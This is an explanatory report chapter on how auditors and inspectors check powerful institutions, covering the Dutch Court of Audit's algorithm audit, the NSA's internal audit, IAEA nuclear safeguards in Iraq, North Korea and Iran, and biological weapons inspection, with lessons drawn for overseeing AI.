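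*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report on the nine algorithms, explains how they were assessed. Each agency had to describe how it limited each risk and supply supporting documents. At least two auditors then rated every safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk, unless the circumstances or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point, and six of the nine failed.

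| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | – |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to addresses | Passed | – |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Flags welfare payments for municipalities to check | Passed | – |
| Enterprise agency | Assesses applications for Covid support | Failed | IT management |
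| Benefits office | Assesses applications for rent allowance | Failed | IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed | IT management |
| Migration department | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Outsourcing and IT management |
| Identity data office | Judges the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Outsourcing; no privacy assessment |
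| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias checks; no privacy assessment |

The Court picked algorithms it thought were likely to have problems, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. It also relied mainly on documents and interviews. Its auditors looked at the models but did not measure whether the algorithms treated groups differently, so they could report that an agency had not checked for bias, but not whether the algorithm was biased. PwC's assessments of Facebook had a similar limitation, though PwC gave a clean report and the Court did not.

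The passport software shows a limit of the Court's legal access. The identity data office had bought the software without clear agreements about how it should work and did not know which features of a photograph it used. The Court could not find out, and neither could rule out that the software rejected people of some nationalities more often. The Act lets the Court audit a company that supplies a public service only if the state has reserved that right. An agency that leaves this right out of a contract therefore limits its auditors as well as itself, and the same would apply to a ministry that buys an AI model.

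### The police system for predicting crime

The police used their Crime Anticipation System to decide where to send officers. The system learned from historical data, and the Court worried that these data reflected past policing. Suppose 100 offences occur in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police record 60 in one and 40 in the other because they patrol the first more heavily. A system trained on those records would rate the first neighbourhood as 50% more dangerous, and the police would send even more officers there. The police had not checked for this kind of bias. They had also collected data on nationality that the system did not use.

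The Dutch justice minister later partly answered this worry. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), a record of answers to the lower house of parliament, he explained that the data came from crimes that citizens and businesses had reported. Patrols would distort such data less. But people in some neighbourhoods may report crime more readily than in others, and until 2022 the system also used neighbourhood statistics such as income. Only a proper check could have shown how much these factors mattered.

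In the government's first response to the audit, the state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the agencies fixed the problems, and accepted the officers' assurance that they could. Several agencies disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the replies from the police and the migration department "particularly worrying". The dispute was partly about which law to apply, and the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022) concerns an objection that the Court should have tested the police against the law on police data, not the general privacy law.

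The Court could not order the police to switch the system off. In February 2026, nearly four years after the audit, a newspaper reported that the police had quietly abandoned it. The minister said that the system's exact benefit had been unclear, that it no longer met current standards, and that repairing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. He attributed the decision to an internal reform the police had begun about a year and a half earlier, and did not mention the Court. The audit may have contributed to the decision, but it did not force it.

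The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, published in 2026, examined iTrechter, a police system that searches number-plate camera data for suspicious patterns. It checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. For example, a prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for longer than a year. But the police had again skipped a legally required privacy assessment. The police team that the audit studied also didn't track what happened after the system flagged a car, so nobody could tell how often the system was right.

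An audit office can also look for algorithms that nobody has declared. In October 2024 the Court reported that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), agencies had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of them, and only 5%, or about 22 systems, were in the official register.

### The NSA's internal audit

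The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also had auditors who found many violations but reported them in secret. In an audit dated 3 May 2012 (AP, *NSA spying broke privacy rules many times*), they counted 2,776 incidents over twelve months in which the agency collected, stored, accessed or distributed legally protected communications without authority. The public learned of the audit 15 months later, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave it to the Washington Post. Gellman (2013) reported in *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds* that such violations had continued since Congress gave the agency broad new powers in 2008.

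Most of the incidents were unintended. ABA Journal's *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times in one-year period* says the main cause was foreigners travelling to the United States while the NSA was tapping their mobile phones, which requires a warrant once they arrive. About a tenth came from typing errors. Some were more serious, and CNN's *NSA broke privacy rules ‘thousands of times each year,’ report says* (2013) mentions the violation of a court order.

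The internal auditors could see individual incidents and their causes, but their total was probably too low because, as Lawfare points out, it covered only the NSA's headquarters and other Washington-area sites. It also counted incidents, not the people affected. In 2008 a programming error confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20, and the NSA intercepted a "large number" of calls from the American capital.

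This level of detail did not routinely reach Congress or the secret court that supervises surveillance, according to a passage from the Post reproduced in Hot Air's *Audit found NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year* (2013). The NSA told staff to use more generic language in reports to the Justice Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and it decided that it did not have to report the interception of the Washington calls. *NSA Violated Law Thousands of Times and Intercepted American Communications* (2013), by the privacy group EPIC, describes training that taught analysts not to give overseers "extraneous information" when they wanted to target someone. Reports can be brief for innocent reasons, but overseers can't judge whether that is the case if they never see what was left out.

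Reggie Walton, the court's chief judge, told the Post that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it and could not investigate violations itself. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, received the 2012 audit only after the newspaper asked her staff about it.

An overseer in this position can learn only what the agency's own staff choose to pass on. If internal auditors notice 60% of violations and report half of those clearly enough for a judge to recognise them, the judge learns of 30%. By the formula in the first section, a judge who thought a violation was 20% likely should still think it about 15% likely after hearing of none.

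The court could act when it knew enough. In 2011 it ruled that one of the NSA's collection methods was unconstitutional, though the agency had already been using it for months. Public disclosure led to broader changes. The government declassified some of the court's opinions, and in 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and let outside lawyers argue before the court in important cases. Congress did not give the court its own investigators, so the judges still depend heavily on what the agency reports.

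### Where the rules on AI stop

Rules on governments' use of AI tend to exempt the agencies that are hardest to observe. The EU AI Act covers the police. The Dutch justice minister told parliament that it bans systems that use only a profile of a person to predict whether they will commit a crime, and sets strict requirements for other systems meant to predict offending. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor runs them. An intelligence service could therefore use software with fewer safeguards than the police would need to use it.

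U.S. federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Outsiders who use these inventories to decide what to examine will find nothing on a drone's targeting software or a system that sorts intercepted messages.

Some officials still have the security clearance and the legal mandate to examine such systems. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have inspectors general, who audit them from within and report to both Congress and the head of the agency. The congressional intelligence committees can demand briefings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, also has staff with clearances, although intelligence agencies have long disputed how far it may examine them.

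American inspectors general are less secure than the members of the Dutch Court. The president can dismiss them, and in January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 at once, including the Defense Department's. The defence secretary can also stop an audit that involves intelligence or operational plans if he judges this necessary for national security, but he must explain the decision to Congress. An inspector general also needs people who can test a frontier model, and the shortage of AI auditors is presumably worse among those with security clearance.

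The companies that supply the models are unlikely to fill the gap. Suppose a developer sells a model to a defence ministry on condition that the ministry doesn't use it to monitor the country's own citizens. The developer might find an ordinary customer's violations in its own logs. But if the ministry runs the model on a classified network, separate from the developer's systems, the logs stay with the ministry, and the developer can read them only if the contract gives cleared employees access. Without that access, only the ministry can check whether it is keeping to the condition. An evaluator embedded at the developer couldn't read the logs either. A better contract would require the ministry to keep the logs and let its inspector general compare them with the agreed terms.

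### Publishing the conclusion without the details

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed audit of software that flags suspicious messages would show their senders how to avoid it. A full list of military AI systems would reveal a country's weaknesses to its rivals. Snowden's documents also revealed lawful surveillance of foreign targets, and an official report on the violations might have prompted many of the same reforms with less harm.

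Cleared auditors can often report their conclusions without revealing how the system works, and Dutch law already provides for this. The Court's board must audit the government's secret spending and income. It must leave confidential findings out of its published reports but may send them to parliament in confidence. An auditor of military AI could likewise announce that a ministry had tested only three of its ten systems before using them, without naming the systems. The public learned a good deal about the NSA from the figure of 2,776 incidents, which did not identify any targets.

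Readers of a report that omits evidence have to take the auditor's word for what that evidence shows, so it matters even more that nobody in the government can dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome conclusion. The auditor could also state whether the omissions affect the conclusions, as METR does in its redaction statements.

This approach fails when a programme's existence is secret. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, knew about the collection of phone records before Snowden revealed it. In 2011 he warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how their government was interpreting the law, but he was not free to tell them what it was doing. An auditor who finds a problem in such a programme can report it only to legislators bound by the same secrecy, who would have to cut the programme's budget or change the law without telling voters why.

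## Nuclear inspection in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Governments can also let foreigners audit them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The agency calls these inspections and the accounting behind them *safeguards*. They are meant to detect *diversion*, in which a state moves nuclear material from peaceful use into weapons or an unexplained use.

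### How inspectors keep count

The state first declares its nuclear material and describes the sites that hold it. For each site, it lists the type, quantity, form and location of the material, and any changes since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors then visit, count the items, measure some of them and send samples to a laboratory. Measuring everything on every visit would take too long, so they seal containers and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can assume the contents haven't changed. The IAEA calls this *continuity of knowledge*.

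The agency also checks whether the books balance. For each site and period, it calculates the *material unaccounted for*:

(opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Inspectors judge whether a gap matters by comparing it with a *significant quantity*, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. *Enrichment* raises that share, and the IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20%.

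The gap should be zero for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but it is never exactly zero for liquids and powders, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about as much as a large commercial plant can handle, and the standard error of its annual balance is 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, a loss must reach about 260 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, before they have a 95% chance of detecting it. Inspectors at such plants therefore need more frequent balances and rely heavily on seals and cameras.

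Inspectors also use the benchmark to decide how many items to test. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a significant quantity would be missing if four cans were empty. Inspectors who test 32 cans at random have an even chance of finding at least one of the four, and need to test 87 for a 90% chance. Auditors of AI companies can't easily do this calculation, because nobody has defined how large a violation has to be before it matters.

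Inspectors also have to notice a loss before the state can finish a weapon, which is called *timely detection*. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. It would take one to three weeks from a pure compound of either, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally check highly enriched material every month. A state that acted the day after a visit could therefore have the metal parts ready before the next one. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the bomb.

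According to an IAEA definition quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, longer gaps between inspections may be acceptable in a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. This is reasonable because a state without secret plants has nowhere to make weapon parts. So even the schedule for checking declared material depends on whether the state's declaration is complete.

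### Iraq's other buildings

In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check its reactor fuel. They found it there every time, including in November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Iraq was also spending billions of dollars on a secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb, and some of this work took place in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors did not enter those buildings, because in practice they went only to agreed points at declared facilities.

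The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme, but with help from satellite images and a defector, inspectors found enrichment equipment that it was trying to hide. In June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while inspectors photographed a convoy carrying some of the equipment. In September, another team found papers on weapon design, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to get the papers back.

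Before the Gulf War, the inspectors had been right about everything Iraq had declared, but their checks were less reassuring than they looked. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash project to make a bomb from the fuel the inspectors were counting. The war interrupted the project. Because inspectors visited only every six months, Iraq might have had most of that time before anyone noticed the fuel was missing.

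### North Korea's plutonium had the wrong age

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples, including dust from the equipment, and laboratories used them to work out when North Korea had separated the plutonium.

They could do this because one type of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into another element, americium, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium and so resets the clock. After *t* years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

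2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

That is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A single operation should have produced plutonium of a single age, but the samples pointed to at least three operations in different years.

Radioactive decay in the samples showed that North Korea had produced plutonium in three operations, but inspectors could not tell from them how much it had made. It might have made only a few grams more than it had declared, or enough for a bomb. Inspectors wanted to examine the waste, and American satellite images suggested that there was some at two undeclared sites. In February 1993 the agency demanded a *special inspection*, which its agreement with North Korea already allowed. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT.

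The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. The Council asked the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor before inspectors could secure the samples they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history, which made the original question even harder to answer.

The United States then negotiated a freeze, and inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear site to monitor it until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The samples had still given other governments 14 years' warning before the test, and the freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight of those years, though North Korea worked on enrichment elsewhere.

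### South Africa opens its records

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons program in March 1993. Inspectors then had to establish whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium.

South Africa gave inspectors access to old sites, former staff and years of operating records from its enrichment plant. Inspectors can use such records to check whether a country has declared all its enriched uranium. A tonne of natural uranium contains only about 7 kg of uranium-235, and whatever does not end up in the product must still be in the waste. Inspectors can therefore estimate how much the plant could have produced and compare this with the declared stock. In South Africa the two were consistent. The records were South Africa's own, but forging them would have required making years of plant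 logs agree with the uranium left in the waste.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to better check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the measures needed new legal powers, which were set out in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Each state can choose whether to accept the protocol.

The protocol covers activities that a secret programme would need even if it diverted no declared material. States must report on uranium mines, nuclear research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at a day's notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site, and can take environmental samples. In Iraq, the protocol would have given them the right to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

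Krawec describes how the agency compares what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and what it learns from other sources, such as scientific papers or other governments. If all of this information is consistent, the agency can draw its *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The conclusion means the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, which is weaker than proof that there are none.

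According to a brochure hosted by the American Nuclear Society, 136 states had such a protocol in force by about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The brochure also says that funding has not kept up with demand. The larger weakness is that the protocol would not have solved the problem in North Korea, where the state refused to honour the agency's existing right of access.

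### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. After years of dispute, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually cut back the inspectors' access.

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned in a statement quoted by Crisis Group that his inspectors were losing confidence that they could maintain continuity of knowledge. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 deal. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never reconstruct a full record of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

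Inspectors could still measure the uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The unverified 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The whole stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, which fits Grossi's warning that it could be enough for up to ten bombs.

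Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The attacks damaged seven facilities that had held declared nuclear material, and no inspector has been inside any of them since.

Two attempts to restore access failed. In Cairo in September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures. By November, inspectors had returned to some of the 13 undamaged facilities, according to Al-Monitor (2025), but later that month Iran declared the agreement void. In February 2026 the agency saw on satellite images that vehicles were regularly using the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. The second attempt came in June, when the American and Iranian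 presidents signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting the uranium under the agency's supervision. Three weeks later Trump declared the memorandum dead, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's November report.

In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Since the February attacks, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia. They have missed about 17 monthly checks of the highly enriched stock. The Associated Press reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing started. At an IAEA Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026,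 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Iran blames the attackers. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, its ambassador said that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its sites. The attacks did cause inspectors to lose track of the uranium, but Iran had already removed the monitoring equipment in 2022, and it ended the Cairo agreement itself. It has also kept inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor, which the June 2025 attacks did not damage. The danger of another attack may justify special precautions for inspectors, but it doesn't explain why Iran won't report on its material at all.

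### Failing to detect, to prove or to enforce

People often describe all three countries as failures of inspection, but different things went wrong, and they need different remedies.

| What went wrong | Where it happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors failed to detect a violation** | Iraq before 1991 | Information about undeclared sites and the right to visit them |
| **Inspectors detected signs of a violation but could not prove what had happened** | North Korea's unknown quantity of plutonium; uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran | Access to waste, records and people |
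| **Inspectors proved a violation but nobody enforced the rules** | North Korea's false declaration in 1992; Iran's failure to cooperate with inspectors | Agreement among powerful states on a response |

Western officials think the uranium traces found in Iran may come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran denies having had such a programme. The traces show that uranium was present where Iran had declared none, but the agency can't establish who put it there or why without a credible explanation from Iran.

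Iran's missing stock doesn't fit in the table. The agency cannot rule out that Iran diverted the uranium, but it has not found that Iran did. An accountant in this position would issue a *disclaimer of opinion*, a statement that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The uranium may be buried under rubble, or Iran may have moved it, so governments are mistaken if they read the agency's report as proof of guilt or innocence.

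Iran's refusal to cooperate, by contrast, was well documented, but the Board still took a long time to act on it. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, which the agency's statute required it to report to the Security Council. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), four Western governments list five meetings from June 2025 to June 2026 at which the Board held off reporting to give Iran more time. It reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, Reuters, 2026).

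The IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, in a resolution that also backed a diplomatic settlement, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank, doesn't expect China or Russia to support new penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026). Both countries voted against the resolution, and either could veto penalties even if the IAEA had better cameras or more inspectors.

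Some states attacked without waiting for the Council. Israel started bombing Iran the day after the Board's finding in 2025. The Business Times reports that Iran accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Iran has an interest in saying so, and the attackers had their own intelligence. But any government that fears an attack now has a reason to worry about what inspectors record.

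Al-Monitor reports that the strikes destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the others. But the strikes also ended the measurements that would have shown what was left. Whether limiting the programme was worth losing those measurements depends largely on where the 440.9 kg of enriched uranium is now.

### Does inspection work only on the willing?

The IAEA's long list of clean results is weak evidence that inspection works. The agency worked in about 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but most of them have never tried to build a bomb. If the initial chance of a violation is very small, a clean report can hardly lower it, and the list would look much the same if inspectors were bad at catching cheats. Some of these states may have behaved well because they feared being caught. The IAEA hopes so, but its glossary describes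 deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

The list also leaves out the material that worries people most. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offer the agency a choice of facilities to inspect, but they do not offer their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular sites or items.

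Sceptics say that inspection works only on states that have nothing to hide. South Africa's case supports them, because inspectors could check its declaration so thoroughly only after the government had decided to give up its weapons. The discovery of other programmes also supports them, because inspectors were often good at confirming a lead but seldom found the first one. A defector helped inspectors in Iraq, an exiled group exposed Natanz in Iran, and Western intelligence services uncovered Libya's enrichment programme. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 before the IAEA knew about it.

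North Korea is the strongest evidence against the sceptics. It admitted inspectors while making a false declaration, and within months their samples showed that the declaration was false. Iran, too, let inspectors measure its uranium closely for years while refusing to explain the traces. Neither government would follow all the rules, but both let inspectors in, and that access was enough for inspectors to learn things the governments wanted to hide. Inspection fails when a state shuts inspectors out altogether.

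States often admit inspectors because a refusal looks suspicious. Military threats weaken this incentive by giving honest states a reason to refuse too. A refusal is weaker evidence of a problem when innocent refusals are common, as with OpenAI's refusals to confirm points for Apollo. Bombing an inspected country could therefore make refusals elsewhere harder to interpret.

Inspection can also work on an unwilling state if other countries force it to admit inspectors. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 because the United States was threatening to invade. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded two weeks later anyway, and its own search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

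## Biological weapons, where inspection has little to count

After the Gulf War, the UN also sent inspectors to Iraq to look for biological weapons, which use germs or natural poisons to sicken and kill. They had a harder job than the nuclear inspectors, who could compare the uranium in a store with the uranium on a list. A stock of bacteria has no fixed size. A single bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and if it and its descendants divide every half hour, then after *t* hours they number

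2^(2*t*)

With enough food, a single bacterium that divides every 30 minutes becomes about 10^15 bacteria, or a kilogram, in 25 hours. A state that handed over its whole stock except for one vial could regrow it in a few days.

Inspectors can learn little from the equipment, because the tanks that grow bacteria for weapons can also grow them for vaccines or animal feed. A laboratory may fill only a few rooms, and its staff can sterilise them in hours. Even a trace of anthrax is weak evidence, since the bacterium lives naturally in the soil of many countries. Around 2000, the Pentagon secretly spent about $1.6 million building a small germ plant in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment, to see whether anyone would notice.

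The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspectors. Its central rule, the *general purpose criterion*, bans everything relevant to such weapons unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep anthrax, and the treaty sets no maximum quantity. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

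### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. In between, it greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. By the late 1980s Biopreparat had some 40 sites and more than 30,000 staff, according to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories.

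One of the military laboratories, in Sverdlovsk, accidentally released anthrax spores in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took the hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores. The official story lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. That year a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, began to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line.

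Meselson's team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores, an amount no inspector could have noticed missing from the stock. Other estimates are much higher. The evidence that settled the matter came from graves, weather records and two doctors' private collection, none of which the laboratory controlled.

The outbreak pointed to one laboratory, and foreign governments learned about the rest mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the civilian organisation was a cover for the weapons programme. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and gave a senior insider's account of the programme. American officials could check some of what he said. In 1995 they visited a plant he had run at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, and found ten 20,000-litre fermentation tanks.

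### The visits of the 1990s

After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Alibek later described how staff had cleaned the sites and rehearsed their answers. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a researcher still told the British inspector David Kelly about work with smallpox, though the researcher's superiors denied it. Only two laboratories in the world, both elsewhere, had permission to keep the virus.

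A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. Alibek, a member of the team, wrote that he saw no sign of an active weapons programme, but that his superiors wanted a report saying there was one. Mutual inspection doesn't build much trust if each side's inspectors have to report what their government already believes.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on wider access. Russia would open its non-military biological sites at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), and working groups would consider mutual visits to military ones. Visitors could take samples, talk to staff and make recordings. The joint statement, archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also called for checking whether the sites had equipment or "excess capacity inconsistent with their stated purpose". This check suits biology better than a search for forbidden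 objects, because inspectors can ask a plant's operators why it has far more tanks than its products need.

The public learned little about the results. In April 1994 a British minister told Parliament that he could not reveal what Britain had learned because the agreement allowed only a confidential exchange of information (Hansard (1994), the parliamentary record). Even the number of sites visited is unclear. Another answer that month lists five Russian sites, the first visited in November 1992 (Hansard (1994)). A later answer in Hansard lists four, the first visited in October 1993, perhaps because it left out the November 1992 visit.

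The visits confirmed that Biopreparat had buildings and equipment that made little sense for a civilian business. They could not establish that the weapons work had stopped, because no foreigner got into the main military laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk. Russia insisted on equal access in return, the three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, and the visits ended in 1994. By then Russian experts had toured Pfizer plants, which helped turn the American drug industry against inspections. Russia says today that it has no biological weapons programme, the United States says that Russia has one, and neither has a way to settle the question.

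### Iraq's growth medium

In Iraq, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which covered all banned weapons except nuclear ones, made progress by counting *growth medium*, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Unlike the bacteria, the medium does not multiply. Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological programme. In autumn 1994, according to FAS, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance of the medium and equipment Iraq had acquired. The result strengthened its suspicion of Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq said made animal feed.

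The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth medium before 1991 and that monitors found 22 tonnes of it unused, which left about 20 tonnes to account for. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), written while the inspectors were still counting, put the missing amount at 17 tonnes. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but UNSCOM calculated that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate, 17 tonnes would have lasted at least 85 years, but the powder keeps for only about five. Iraq had also bought the medium in large drums, whereas hospitals normally use small bottles because it soon spoils once opened.

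UNSCOM proved that paperwork Iraq had presented to support its story was forged. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, this evidence emerged in March 1995, while at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift trade sanctions, and it convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

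That denial lasted until August, when Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The government, evidently afraid of what he would say, led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm, blamed Kamal for hiding them, and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. In October UNSCOM reported that Iraq had deployed these weapons and prepared them for use (*Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*). Kamal's defection mattered mainly because it led Iraq to release the papers. Iraq had already admitted to a programme five weeks before he left, largely because of an import record it couldn't explain.

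The same method could not establish how much Iraq had made or whether any was left. Iraq declared about 30,000 litres of concentrated agent, but UNSCOM thought it could have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it claimed, according to *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. UNSCOM (1999) concluded that it could not present a material balance for the biological programme because there was "no firm basis for either side". Inspectors never accounted for about 2,160 kg of growth medium, according to the Commonwealth Institute. That gap was only 5% of the imports and could reflect poor records, but the missing medium could also have been enough to grow a large quantity of anthrax.

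In 2003 the American and British governments treated such gaps as signs of hidden weapons. The American search team later found no stockpile and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Iraq had done this in secret and kept few records, so it could not prove its account when it later told the truth.

### How far to trust a defector

Defectors helped expose the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, but they have reasons to exaggerate, since a dramatic story can earn them asylum and money. Suppose a defector reports a secret programme 80% of the time if there is one and 20% of the time if there isn't. A government that thinks a programme 20% likely should raise that to 50% after one such report, and to 80% after a second. The rise to 80% is justified only if the second defector isn't repeating the first. The Soviet defectors Pasechnik and Alibek had worked in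 different parts of Biopreparat, and visitors could compare their accounts with actual buildings.

An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball was a much weaker source. He told German intelligence that Iraq made germ weapons in mobile laboratories, and American analysts relied on him without questioning him themselves. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the Security Council in February 2003. UN inspectors were back in Iraq by then and had found nothing to support it. In 2011 the engineer admitted he had invented the story.

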